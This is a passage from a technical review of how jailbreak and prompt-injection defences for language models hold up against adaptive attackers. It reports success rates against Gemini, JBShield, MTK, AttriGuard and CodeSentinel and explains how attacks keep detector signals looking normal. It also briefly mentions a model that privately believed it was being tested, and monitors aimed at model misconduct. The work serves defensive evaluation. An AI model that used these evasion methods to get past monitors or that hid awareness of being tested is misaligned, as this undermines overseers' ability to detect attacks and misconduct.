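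An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the label. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) reports that small changes to a sentence largely disrupted the explanations of up to 86% of the texts tested. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) used language models to choose substitute words that fit the context, so the altered texts stayed fluent. If a defence deletes the few words ranked most important, a light rewording could change which words it deletes.

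Text makes the attacker's search harder than images do. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, and swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Abdukhamidov and colleagues give the example "I do not dislike this movie", which contains a negative word but is not a negative sentence. This difficulty may partly explain why their success rates were lower than the 96% or more that Zhang and colleagues reached on images, although Abdukhamidov and colleagues also had less access to the models.

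That difficulty protects a chatbot less than it protects a classifier of film reviews, because an attacker can change any part of a jailbreak prompt that isn't needed to get a useful reply. No limit like Carlini's 0.01 applies to jailbreak prompts.

Additive scores constrain an attacker more in text than in images, because a prompt has far fewer parts. Raising the probability of agreement by 0.9 in a 40-token prompt means changing the scores by at least 0.02 per token on average. But the sum of the scores only shows how far the output moved, which the defender can measure without an explainer. It does not determine how the tokens rank, and a defence that acts on flagged words depends on that ranking. Attackers of image explainers had to reproduce a whole map that would satisfy a human observer, but against a defence that weakens the top-scoring quarter of a 40-token prompt, an attacker only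 needs to keep the words that matter out of the ten highest-scoring tokens.

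## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows the explainer

Most published success rates for explanation-guided defences come from static tests, which are a poor guide to how a defence will perform against an attacker who keeps trying after a refusal. An attacker who can run the defence's explainer can also check each new version of a prompt before sending it. Carlini eventually got past AmI with every photograph, although he did not design his attack around the defence.

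### Static and adaptive tests at Google

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, compares the two kinds of test in unusual detail. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar event that Gemini will read while working for a user. The text has to make Gemini send the attacker private information from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. For each scenario, the researchers created 2,000 prompts with different invented conversations. Three automated attack programs developed their text on some of these prompts, and the researchers measured success on 500 others. An attack succeeded only if Gemini called the function that sent the right data to the attacker.

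Without a defence, at least one attack program succeeded on more than 70% of the test prompts in every scenario, and developing a highly successful text cost less than $10. Shi and colleagues then tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0, first against text developed on the undefended model (a static attack) and then against text developed with the defence in place (an adaptive attack). The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and program.

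In the other eight, the adaptive attacker did worse, although it had more information. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the attack programs a noisy signal to learn from without making the model any harder to attack. Researchers who tested image classifiers had met the same problem years earlier. A tester should therefore try both kinds of attack and report the higher success rate.

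The gap was larger for Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on successful attacks paired with the correct responses. On 1,799 prompts containing text developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate was 92% for Gemini 2.0 and 18% for Gemini 2.5. New text developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded much more often.

| Where the attacker planted the text | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
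|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues had kept the calendar function out of the training data to see whether the training would carry over to it. The training largely or partly carried over against two of the three programs, but TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time after 2,160 queries. The static figure of 18% is not exactly comparable, because it covers five functions and several kinds of private data. Even so, the researchers write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped at the static test.

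Some defences remained effective. A plain warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text, limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0's calendar scenario and to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5, even though TAP had adapted to the warning on Gemini 2.0. But the warning could also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to.

These tests concern prompt injection, which is in some ways harder for the attacker than a jailbreak. The planted text has to work in conversations the attacker has never seen and produce one particular function call. Someone writing a jailbreak prompt controls the whole message and can succeed with many different replies.

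Published defences generally do badly against determined attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on 12 defences that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. As far as is publicly known, none of the 12 scores the words of a prompt. The closest to such a defence is MELON, which runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced and raises an alarm if the agent still makes the same tool call. The attack succeeded against MELON 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked.

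### What a credible test has to state

An attack's success rate means little unless the tester states what the attacker knew. For an explanation-guided defence, this includes the model's weights, the explainer, the output being explained, the share of words the defence flags, and what the defence does to those words. If a smaller model does the scoring, as in CausalArmor, the attacker should have that model too. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know a system's design, because a design that protects every user is hard to keep secret.

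*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) gives a good example of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. It tests JBShield, a jailbreak detector that measures signals inside the model, against an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients as well as the detector's reference data and thresholds. The attacker cannot change the model or the reference data, and may only add a string of tokens to a harmful request. The test therefore does not show how JBShield would handle a request rewritten as fluent prose.

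The tester should also state how much effort the attacker was allowed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Shi and colleagues put more value on making attacks take more effort, since they do not expect any defence to make a model immune. Reporting the success rate at several levels of effort lets readers apply either standard. If the rate is still rising at the highest level tested, the final figure is only a lower limit.

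Who ran the test matters as well. Designers know their defence best and are often in the best position to find its weaknesses, as Nasr and colleagues point out, but they have less reason than outsiders to keep looking. JBShield's designers reported that adaptive attacks never succeeded on Llama-3-8B, but Derya and Sunar later reached success rates of up to 53.4% on the same model. The original paper did not describe its adaptive attack in detail, and Derya and Sunar could not find public code for it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers release their code and make it easy for people to attack a defence by hand. On a selection of their own scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

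An attack should count as a success only if the model gives a harmful answer and the attack escapes the defence. Derya and Sunar's early attempts show why a tester needs both conditions. One kind of attack overcame the model's tendency to refuse for 98 of 100 requests, but JBShield flagged most of the results and only six attacks met both conditions. Another kind got past JBShield with all 94 strings it produced, but only half of these drew a harmful answer.

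The safest method is to count the attacks that meet both conditions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues instead multiply the attack success rate, *a*, by the share of attacks that the detector misses, *m*. The true figure can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, a + m − 1) ≤ share that succeed and escape ≤ min(a, m).

In one test, 38% of attacks succeeded and the detector missed 48%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate that 18% of attacks both succeeded and went undetected, but this assumes that the two outcomes are independent. Without knowing how much they overlap, the true figure could be anything from 0% to 38%.

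The judge can also distort the result. An attack program that improves its prompts by trial and error may find one that produces a harmless reply the judge marks as harmful. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand.

### Token Highlighter's adaptive test

Hu and colleagues adapted two of their six attacks, GCG and TAP, to Token Highlighter. The attack success rate rose by 0.10 for GCG and 0.04 for TAP on Vicuna, and by 0.02 and 0.01 on Llama-2. Hu and colleagues call these increases minor. Adding them to the static results for Vicuna gives rates of about 0.24 for GCG and 0.42 for TAP, compared with 0.87 and 0.63 without a defence. Token Highlighter still stopped many attacks on Vicuna, but GCG's success rate was about 70% higher than in the static test.

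Hu and colleagues ran the test themselves, and their conference paper does not state how many steps or queries they allowed, so the small increases could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacks were weak. The paper describes the defence as fully transparent only to the adapted GCG, so the adapted TAP may have had less information about the defence.

The other four attacks had no adaptive version. They include the many-shot prompts and the handwritten AIM template, two of the attacks that Token Highlighter handled best. AIM is also the attack that started working again when Hu and colleagues weakened the flagged tokens slightly less. This suggests that someone revising the template by hand might find a version that works, though this would need to be tested.

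Success rates also do not reveal which of the three assumptions gave way. A tester could find out by examining each adaptive prompt that succeeded:

1. Run the model on many altered copies of the prompt, without using the explainer, and look for a small set of words whose removal restores refusal. If there is no such set, concentration has failed.
2. If there is one, check whether the explainer places those words among the flagged ones. If it does not, ranking has failed.
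3. If the defence flagged the right words and the model still answered, recovery has failed.

A better explainer can correct a ranking failure, but it cannot help when no small set of words is responsible for the jailbreak.

### Ranking: detectors whose signal stayed normal

Some detectors measure signals inside the model instead of scoring words. They depend on a version of the ranking assumption, since the signal has to reflect whatever is making the model comply. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested four of them with attacks designed for each one:

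- HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's state at the last token of the prompt matches a direction associated with refusal.
- SaP learns the boundaries of a "safe" region in one layer and flags prompts that fall outside it.
- HSF is a small classifier that labels the last layer's states for the final few tokens.
- GradSafe, the closest of the four to Token Highlighter, compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of known harmful prompts.

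The detectors' thresholds again allowed false alarms on about 5% of ordinary prompts. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught, first in a static test with ordinary GCG prompts and then in the adaptive test. The last two columns give the researchers' estimate of the share of adaptive attacks that both succeeded and escaped detection. The bottom row is the researchers' own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK).

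| Detector | Caught, static (Llama-2) | Caught, adaptive (Llama-2) | Caught, adaptive (Vicuna) | Succeeded and escaped (Llama-2) | Succeeded and escaped (Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

On Llama-2, HiddenDetect ended up flagging 9% of harmless prompts but only 4% of attacks, which is worse than chance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to how little these detectors measure. An attacker who keeps one layer or one score looking normal can still use the rest of the network to influence the reply. They note that a prompt can stay within every boundary of SaP's safe region while its internal state still varies widely, because that state has thousands of dimensions.

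MTK first stores the model's internal states for 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. For each new prompt, it sorts all 1,600 references at every layer from closest to farthest and records the positions of the nearest harmless ones. A harmless prompt usually has harmless neighbours at every layer, so these positions stay near the top of the order. A jailbreak prompt tends to start near the harmful references and move towards the harmless ones in later layers. MTK turns the positions into a list with one number per layer, and an anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags unusual lists.

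The researchers tried three attacks on MTK, each at nine settings that gave different weight to escaping detection, with 1,000 rounds of optimisation for each. They estimated that at most 19% of attacks both drew a harmful answer and escaped detection. At some settings the detector caught far fewer attacks, only 29% in one case, but avoiding detection constrained the attacks so much that just 21% of them still drew a harmful answer.

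Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the pattern of neighbours across layers is hard for a jailbreak prompt to imitate. They also point out that ranks have no gradients, so the attacker has to optimise an approximation of what MTK measures. The second reason is less reassuring, because it may show only that the attack was weak. A model can be difficult to optimise against and still be easy to jailbreak, as in the eight combinations of defence and attack where Google's adaptive attacks did worse.

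The sample may also have been small. For the attack that the researchers consider the strongest, all nine detection rates are multiples of 1/21, allowing for rounding. This suggests that each rate comes from about 21 prompts, although the paper describes a test set of 500 attacks. If so, a single prompt changes the rate by about five percentage points. The 76% detection rate for Llama-2 in the table comes from these results.

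### Ranking again: how JBShield failed

JBShield measures one signal that indicates harmful content and another that indicates a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds. Derya and Sunar attacked it with 100 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B and allowed 600 rounds of optimisation per request. They counted an attack as successful if a separate model classified the reply as unsafe and JBShield had not flagged the prompt.

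The final attack had an average success rate of 46.2% over five configurations and reached 53.4% in the best one. Both figures are shares of the attack strings that the program produced, not of the 100 requests. In the best configuration the program produced 88 strings, so the attack worked for about 47 of the 100 requests.

In every configuration, the jailbreak signal stayed above its threshold for all the strings, but the harm signal fell below its threshold for almost all of them. JBShield flags a prompt only when both signals exceed their thresholds, so it raised no alarm for those strings. Recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 example prompts of each kind did not help. Requiring only one signal would have caught these prompts, but it would probably cause more false alarms, and an attacker would then adapt to the new rule.

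Derya and Sunar noticed that their attack left traces at several layers, which a detector that looks at one layer for each signal could not register. They used this to build a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's state matches the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. It then calculates how far these numbers, *f*, lie from what is typical:

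d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

Here μ contains the average of each number over ordinary prompts, and the matrix Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. In the result, called the Mahalanobis distance, a small departure in a number that varies little can count for more than a large one in a number that varies a lot.

The "ordinary" prompts include plain harmful requests as well as harmless ones, because the model normally refuses the harmful ones by itself. Both kinds had a median distance of 2.7, compared with 7.1 for the attacks that had beaten JBShield. RTV separated those attacks from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.99.

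That result was static, since the attacks had been aimed at JBShield. When Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They attribute this to a conflict between weakening the refusal signal to get an answer and keeping that signal normal at many points to escape detection. They do not think the number of measurements alone explains the result, since earlier researchers had got past detectors that applied the same distance to thousands of dimensions. Derya and Sunar designed RTV, so their result needs the same caution as the 0% that JBShield's designers reported.

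### Recovery: refusal did not return

JBShield also has a version that tries to restore refusal. When it finds the harm signal, it strengthens that signal inside the model, and when it finds the jailbreak signal, it weakens it:

h′ = h + δₜvₜ if the harm signal is present, and h′ = h − δⱼvⱼ if the jailbreak signal is present,

where *h* is the model's internal state, the two *v* are the directions of the signals and the two δ set how strongly JBShield changes the state. Each change depends only on its own signal, so one quiet signal does not switch off the other half of the defence.

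The jailbreak signal stayed active in the successful attacks, so this version should have weakened it each time, but attacks still succeeded at rates of up to 30.7%. The defence had correctly identified one part of what was wrong with these prompts, but correcting that part did not always restore refusal. A defence that weakens flagged words could fail in the same way if it flags only some of the responsible words.

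### Concentration: when the user's request shares the cause

AttriGuard, which checks whether an agent would still take an action after a second model has weakened the instructions in its documents, held up better than other defences in the same test. He et al. adapted the attack framework of Nasr et al. and gave the attacker a description of each defence, the user's exact task and the defence's decisions as they happened, which is more than a real attacker would usually know. They sampled 61 cases from AgentDojo and allowed 200 full attempts per case, and later 500. The table shows the results with Gemini-2.5 as the agent. PIGuard is a trained classifier for injected instructions, and PromptArmor uses a language model to remove them.

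| Defence | Success, static | Success, 200 attempts | Success, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

On Llama-3.3-70B, attacks with up to 200 attempts succeeded against AttriGuard 9.8% of the time. They succeeded 24.6% of the time against the best competing defence, MetaSecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist injections.

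MELON and AttriGuard both compare two runs of the agent, so using a second run does not by itself explain AttriGuard's result. The two defences differ in what they change between runs. MELON replaces the user's request but leaves the attacker's text unchanged, so the attacker can write text that makes the agent behave differently in the two runs. AttriGuard keeps the request and rewrites the attacker's text.

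He and colleagues offer a further reason. Some attack texts were written to influence the rewriting model or the model that judges whether two tool calls match. These attacks failed, which the researchers attribute to both models receiving short inputs and narrow instructions. An agent is easier to divert because it works with a long history and many possible actions.

All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. This is a reasonable step when a user has asked for information and the website offers more, so the attacker could remove anything that resembled a command and leave only a mild suggestion. The agent still made the visit when the document was weakened, because the user's request already gave it most of the reason to go. This is a failure of concentration, since no passage in the document was mainly responsible for the action. He et al. argue that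 AttriGuard did not misattribute the action, as the request did support it. The user would still have preferred the agent not to visit the website, and a visit gives the attacker another chance to show the agent text.

A rate of 6.6% is 4 cases out of 61, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3% and 16%. He and colleagues used a stricter rewriting setting in this test than in their main experiments. On GPT-4.1-mini, this setting lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 70.6% to 67.7%. The published usefulness figures for Gemini and Llama therefore describe a slightly milder defence than the one tested against the adaptive attacks.

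AttnTrace uses attention to trace an output back to the passages behind it. To defeat it, an attacker has to cause the unwanted output and also keep the responsible passages out of the top of its ranking. Wang, Geng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the user's instruction, the other documents and the model's weights. They report that AttnTrace withstood an attack they optimised against it under these conditions.

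Wang and colleagues also tested a case that strains the concentration assumption, where two planted passages produce the unwanted output only together. AttnTrace found 98% of the passages with injected instructions and 99% of those with false information. TracLLM, an earlier tracing method, found 98% and 91%, and took about 16 times as long. They explain that every output token draws on all the text before it, so the attention weights already reflect the combined influence of several passages. Methods that remove passages have to try different combinations to detect that influence.

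When the defender investigates a closed model, AttnTrace works from an open model that the attacker can also download, so it is still realistic to assume that the attacker has access to those weights. The attacker can then rehearse the investigation before planting any text, but the text still has to work on the closed model, whose weights the attacker does not have.

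## Reducing the defence's dependence on one explainer

An attacker who knows the explainer can look for prompts that it scores wrongly. This was easier in the image attacks described earlier because the label and the explanation came from separate calculations. One remedy is to compute the explainer's scores from the same runs that produce the verdict.

### Scores taken from a vote

Some defences already run the model on many damaged copies of each prompt. RA-LLM (2023) drops random words from each copy, has the model answer it, and uses keywords to label the reply harmful or harmless. It accepts or rejects the prompt based on these labels.

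Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, use these runs to score the words as well. If a prompt has *d* words, the score of word *i* is

score(i) = (1/d) × (copies with word *i* that received the final verdict ÷ all copies with word *i*).

If a 20-word prompt gets the verdict "harmful" and 90% of the copies containing a certain word got that label, the word scores 0.9/20, or 0.045. Wang and Jia prove that the scores add up to the verdict's share of the vote and rank the words in the same order as Shapley values for the vote. Calculating those Shapley values by ordinary sampling could take a million runs (1,000 copies of each of 1,000 altered prompts). EnsembleSHAP adds about 0.03 seconds, but only for a defender who already runs the copies, which meant generating 500 replies to every prompt in the jailbreak test.

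The number of words in each copy affects whether the scores can distinguish the parts that matter from those that don't. Suppose the model agrees to the earlier three-part prompt whenever part A or part B is present. If each copy keeps one part, A and B score 1/3 each and C scores 0. If each copy keeps two parts, every copy contains A or B, so all three parts score 1/3 even though C has no effect.

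### What the guarantee covers

Wang and Jia's guarantee covers an attacker who changes at most *T* words of a text to flip the majority verdict. They prove a lower bound on how many of the changed words must then appear among the *e* highest-scoring words, but the rest of the ranking may change.

The proof uses the fact that a copy's label can change only if the copy contains a changed word. To win the vote, the attacker must change the labels of many copies, and each of those copies raises the scores of the changed words it contains. If each copy keeps *k* words and the original label led by a share Δ of the copies, the changed words' scores for the new label must rise by at least Δ/(2*k*) in total.

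For example, suppose a text has 20 words, each copy keeps four, and 80% of the copies get the label "harmful". The lead is 0.6, so to reverse the verdict, the changed words' scores must rise by a total of at least 0.6/8 = 0.075. No word can score more than 1/20 = 0.05, so changing one word isn't enough. If the attacker changes two words, neither score can rise by more than 0.05, so each must rise by at least 0.025. If every word's score for "harmless" started at 0.01, both changed words end at 0.035 or higher. An unchanged word gains only from copies that it shares with a changed word and can reach at most about 0.025, so both changed words must top the list.

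Wang and Jia calculated how much the theorem guarantees for text and image classifiers, but not for jailbreaks. When an attacker could alter five patches of an image, the theorem guaranteed that the explanation would include 84% of the altered patches on one set of images and 63% on another.

EnsembleSHAP was also tested on film reviews, using a classifier trained to respond to a meaningless trigger word that was inserted three times in each review. Its top five words included 89% of the inserted triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values computed on the classifier without the vote. This suggests that EnsembleSHAP can identify a cause that appears several times in a text, though the attack did not try to mislead the explainer.

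### Jailbreaks outside the guarantee

Erase-and-check guarantees a minimum detection rate for harmful requests with a short added string, while EnsembleSHAP's guarantee concerns the explanation. Both guarantees hold only if the attacker's changes are limited. A long role-play prompt written from scratch is not a small change to an existing text, so neither guarantee applies to it.

A GCG prompt can also exceed the limit. In the jailbreak test, each copy kept 60% of the prompt. If the request has 16 tokens and the string has 20, each copy keeps about 22 of the 36 tokens, so every copy contains part of the string. The attacker could then influence every vote, and the theorem would not guarantee anything about the ranking. The theorem also assumes a plain majority vote, whereas the jailbreak test used a threshold of 0.1.

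The test used 100 prompts from each of three attacks, all of which had succeeded against Vicuna-7B. Wang and Jia checked how many of the ten highest-scoring words belonged to the harmful request inside the prompt. They again used Shapley values and LIME to explain the model without the vote.

| Explainer | GCG | AutoDAN | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 65.1% | 30.6% | 13.7% |
| LIME | 65.4% | 33.5% | 33.2% |
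| EnsembleSHAP | 66.4% | 43.4% | 37.8% |

In the GCG column, EnsembleSHAP does only slightly better than a random choice would, because the request makes up about 44% of such a short prompt. AutoDAN and DAN prompts are much longer, so a random choice would rarely hit the request, and EnsembleSHAP clearly does better than chance on them.

The explainer identified the reason for refusing. It scored words by their influence on the verdict "harmful", so the top words tended to be the harmful request itself, which a defence should not delete. The scores are better suited to showing a reviewer why the defence rejected a prompt.

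Wang and Jia also tried two newer attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, one with prompts averaging 372 words. They scored ten-word segments, and deleting the highest-scoring 20% reversed the verdict for 88% of one attack's prompts and 94% of the other's. In a 372-word prompt, that is about 75 words, and they did not report the effect of deleting random segments.

### Reading more than one position

Defences that measure the model's internal state often depend on a single token position. SafeSwitch uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the state at the last token of the prompt. If the probe does not flag the prompt, the part of the defence that produces refusals never runs.

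In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained such probes for three models on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on 900 jailbreak prompts made by putting harmful requests into published templates. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 95.0% of plain harmful requests but only 72.2% of the jailbreaks. A probe 16 times as wide caught 78.0% of the jailbreaks, but on OLMo3-7B the wider probe did worse.

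The Llama probe missed 250 jailbreaks. In 87 of them, Doda could locate the original request by matching its tokens. When he ran the same probe at every position, its highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token. The alarm threshold is 0.5, so the probe would have caught all 87 if it had been run on the request's tokens. The result does not cover the other 163, some of which may have disguised the request.

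However, raising an alarm whenever any position scores highly does not work, because this rule flagged every harmless question in XSTest as well as every jailbreak. On Llama, the highest score in a harmless question also averaged 0.998.

Doda therefore looked at how the internal state changes over the whole prompt. He compressed the state at each token to 64 numbers, *z*, and fitted two statistical models of such sequences, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. A prompt of *n* tokens gets the score

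s = (1/n) × [log p_harmful(z₁, …, zₙ) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, zₙ)].

The table shows the results with thresholds set on the training prompts.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught, last token | Jailbreaks caught, whole prompt | XSTest flagged, last token | XSTest flagged, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

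Reading the whole prompt improved both measures on every model. But longer prompts tended to score higher, with rank correlations between 0.25 and 0.48 in five of six groups, and the jailbreak templates make prompts longer. The study had no long harmless prompts, such as an ordinary role-play, which a fair test would include. Doda calls the method a diagnostic and did not test it against an adaptive attacker. The best evidence on adaptive attacks is Derya and Sunar's test of RTV, which also reads several positions.

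### Describing the internal state in words

A probe detects only what its designer trained it to recognise. Another kind of tool translates a model's internal state into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an internal state into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original.

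The method does not assume that a few words of the prompt are responsible, and it can reveal things that the model does not write down. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions exposed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. However, training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description may help rebuild the state and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their case studies with independent methods.

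Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. His team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He says monitoring the internal state is becoming urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The team's main concern is misconduct by the model itself, so the update is not evidence that such monitors stop jailbreak prompts. The monitors also require white-box access.

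### Combining checks that fail for different reasons

A check that is too unreliable to use alone can still be useful as one of several. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeSentinel*, combine an explainer with two other checks to protect coding assistants from prompt injections. Attackers can hide these in the comments, text strings and variable names of code that the assistant reads. CodeSentinel separates the code into such pieces and examines them in three layers:

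1. Layer 1 looks for suspicious patterns, such as phrases that override instructions, invisible characters and eye-catching code that the program never uses.
2. Layer 2 uses a small local model to find pieces that contain unusually improbable text.
3. Layer 3 replaces one piece at a time with something neutral and measures how far the local model's prediction moves. To save time, it tests only a limited number of pieces, chosen because they are surprising in their context.

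If any layer flags a piece, CodeSentinel removes or neutralises it in the copy that the assistant reads. Across six kinds of attack, it identified malicious pieces with an average F1 of 0.80, against 0.70 for the best rival. It lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5.1-Codex-mini from 18.3% to 5.8%. On harmless code, the cleaning lowered the pass rate on one set of programming tasks by 6.2 points.

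Cheng and colleagues then tested three attacks by someone who knew the design. All three exploited Layer 3.

| Weakness that the attack exploited | Score before | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 tests a limited number of pieces | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Layer 3 ignores pieces that are not surprising | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Layer 3 changes one piece at a time | 0.82 | 0.62 |

Cheng and colleagues call these F1 scores in the text and stress that F1 never fell below 0.62, but they label the same numbers AUROC in the table caption. The caption may be right, because the overall AUROC elsewhere in the paper is also 0.82, while the average F1 is 0.80. If so, 0.62 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

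Cheng and colleagues explain that repeating a trigger makes each copy seem less influential, as in the earlier three-part example. Surprising but harmless pieces can also use up the limited number of tests. Changing several pieces at once, as EnsembleSHAP's random copies do, should help with repeated triggers, though it would take more runs.

There is some evidence that the other layers help when an attack defeats one signal. Cheng and colleagues also tested both CodeSentinel and DePA, a rival defence that looks for improbable lines of code, on attacks optimised against DePA. DePA's F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.23, while CodeSentinel's fell from 0.81 to 0.72.

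The rule for combining the checks matters too. Unlike JBShield, which needed two signals at once, CodeSentinel acts when any layer raises an alarm, so an attacker has to get past all of them. This rule also causes more false alarms. If three checks each miss 30% of attacks and wrongly flag 5% of harmless prompts, and their errors are independent, acting on any alarm would miss 2.7% of attacks but flag 14.3% of harmless prompts. An adaptive attacker will look for prompts that all three miss, so the real miss rate would be higher, while users would still face the extra false alarms.

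### Whether to show users the flagged words

Wang and Jia argue that users of a jailbreak defence need to see which parts of a prompt led to the verdict. Someone whose question about killing a Python process was refused could then reword it, or point out the mistake in an appeal. Appeals that name particular words would also show the defender which words cause the most false positives.

Displaying the flagged words also helps attackers, as such information did in Abdukhamidov and colleagues' attacks on text classifiers. An attacker who sees only refusals needs many attempts to find out which words matter, and a service can limit attempts. Hiding the flagged words does little against a white-box attacker, who can run the explainer directly.

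The benefit to honest users also depends on how faithful the explanation is. The words that Token Highlighter flagged in harmless questions, such as "How" and "Please", would give a puzzled user no useful information. Even EnsembleSHAP's lists for DAN prompts consisted mostly of words from outside the harmful request.

For a public chatbot, a sensible compromise is to tell the user which rule the prompt seemed to break and to show the word scores only to the person reviewing an appeal. This requires staff, who would have about 500 appeals a day to read if users appealed 1% of the 49,950 false alarms in the earlier example.

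The case for disclosure is stronger with prompt injections, where the user is the intended victim. A programmer who sees that CodeSentinel removed a comment can restore it if it was harmless, or stop using the source if it was not. The person who planted the comment does not normally see the notice of its removal, but could still learn what CodeSentinel removes by running it on their own code.
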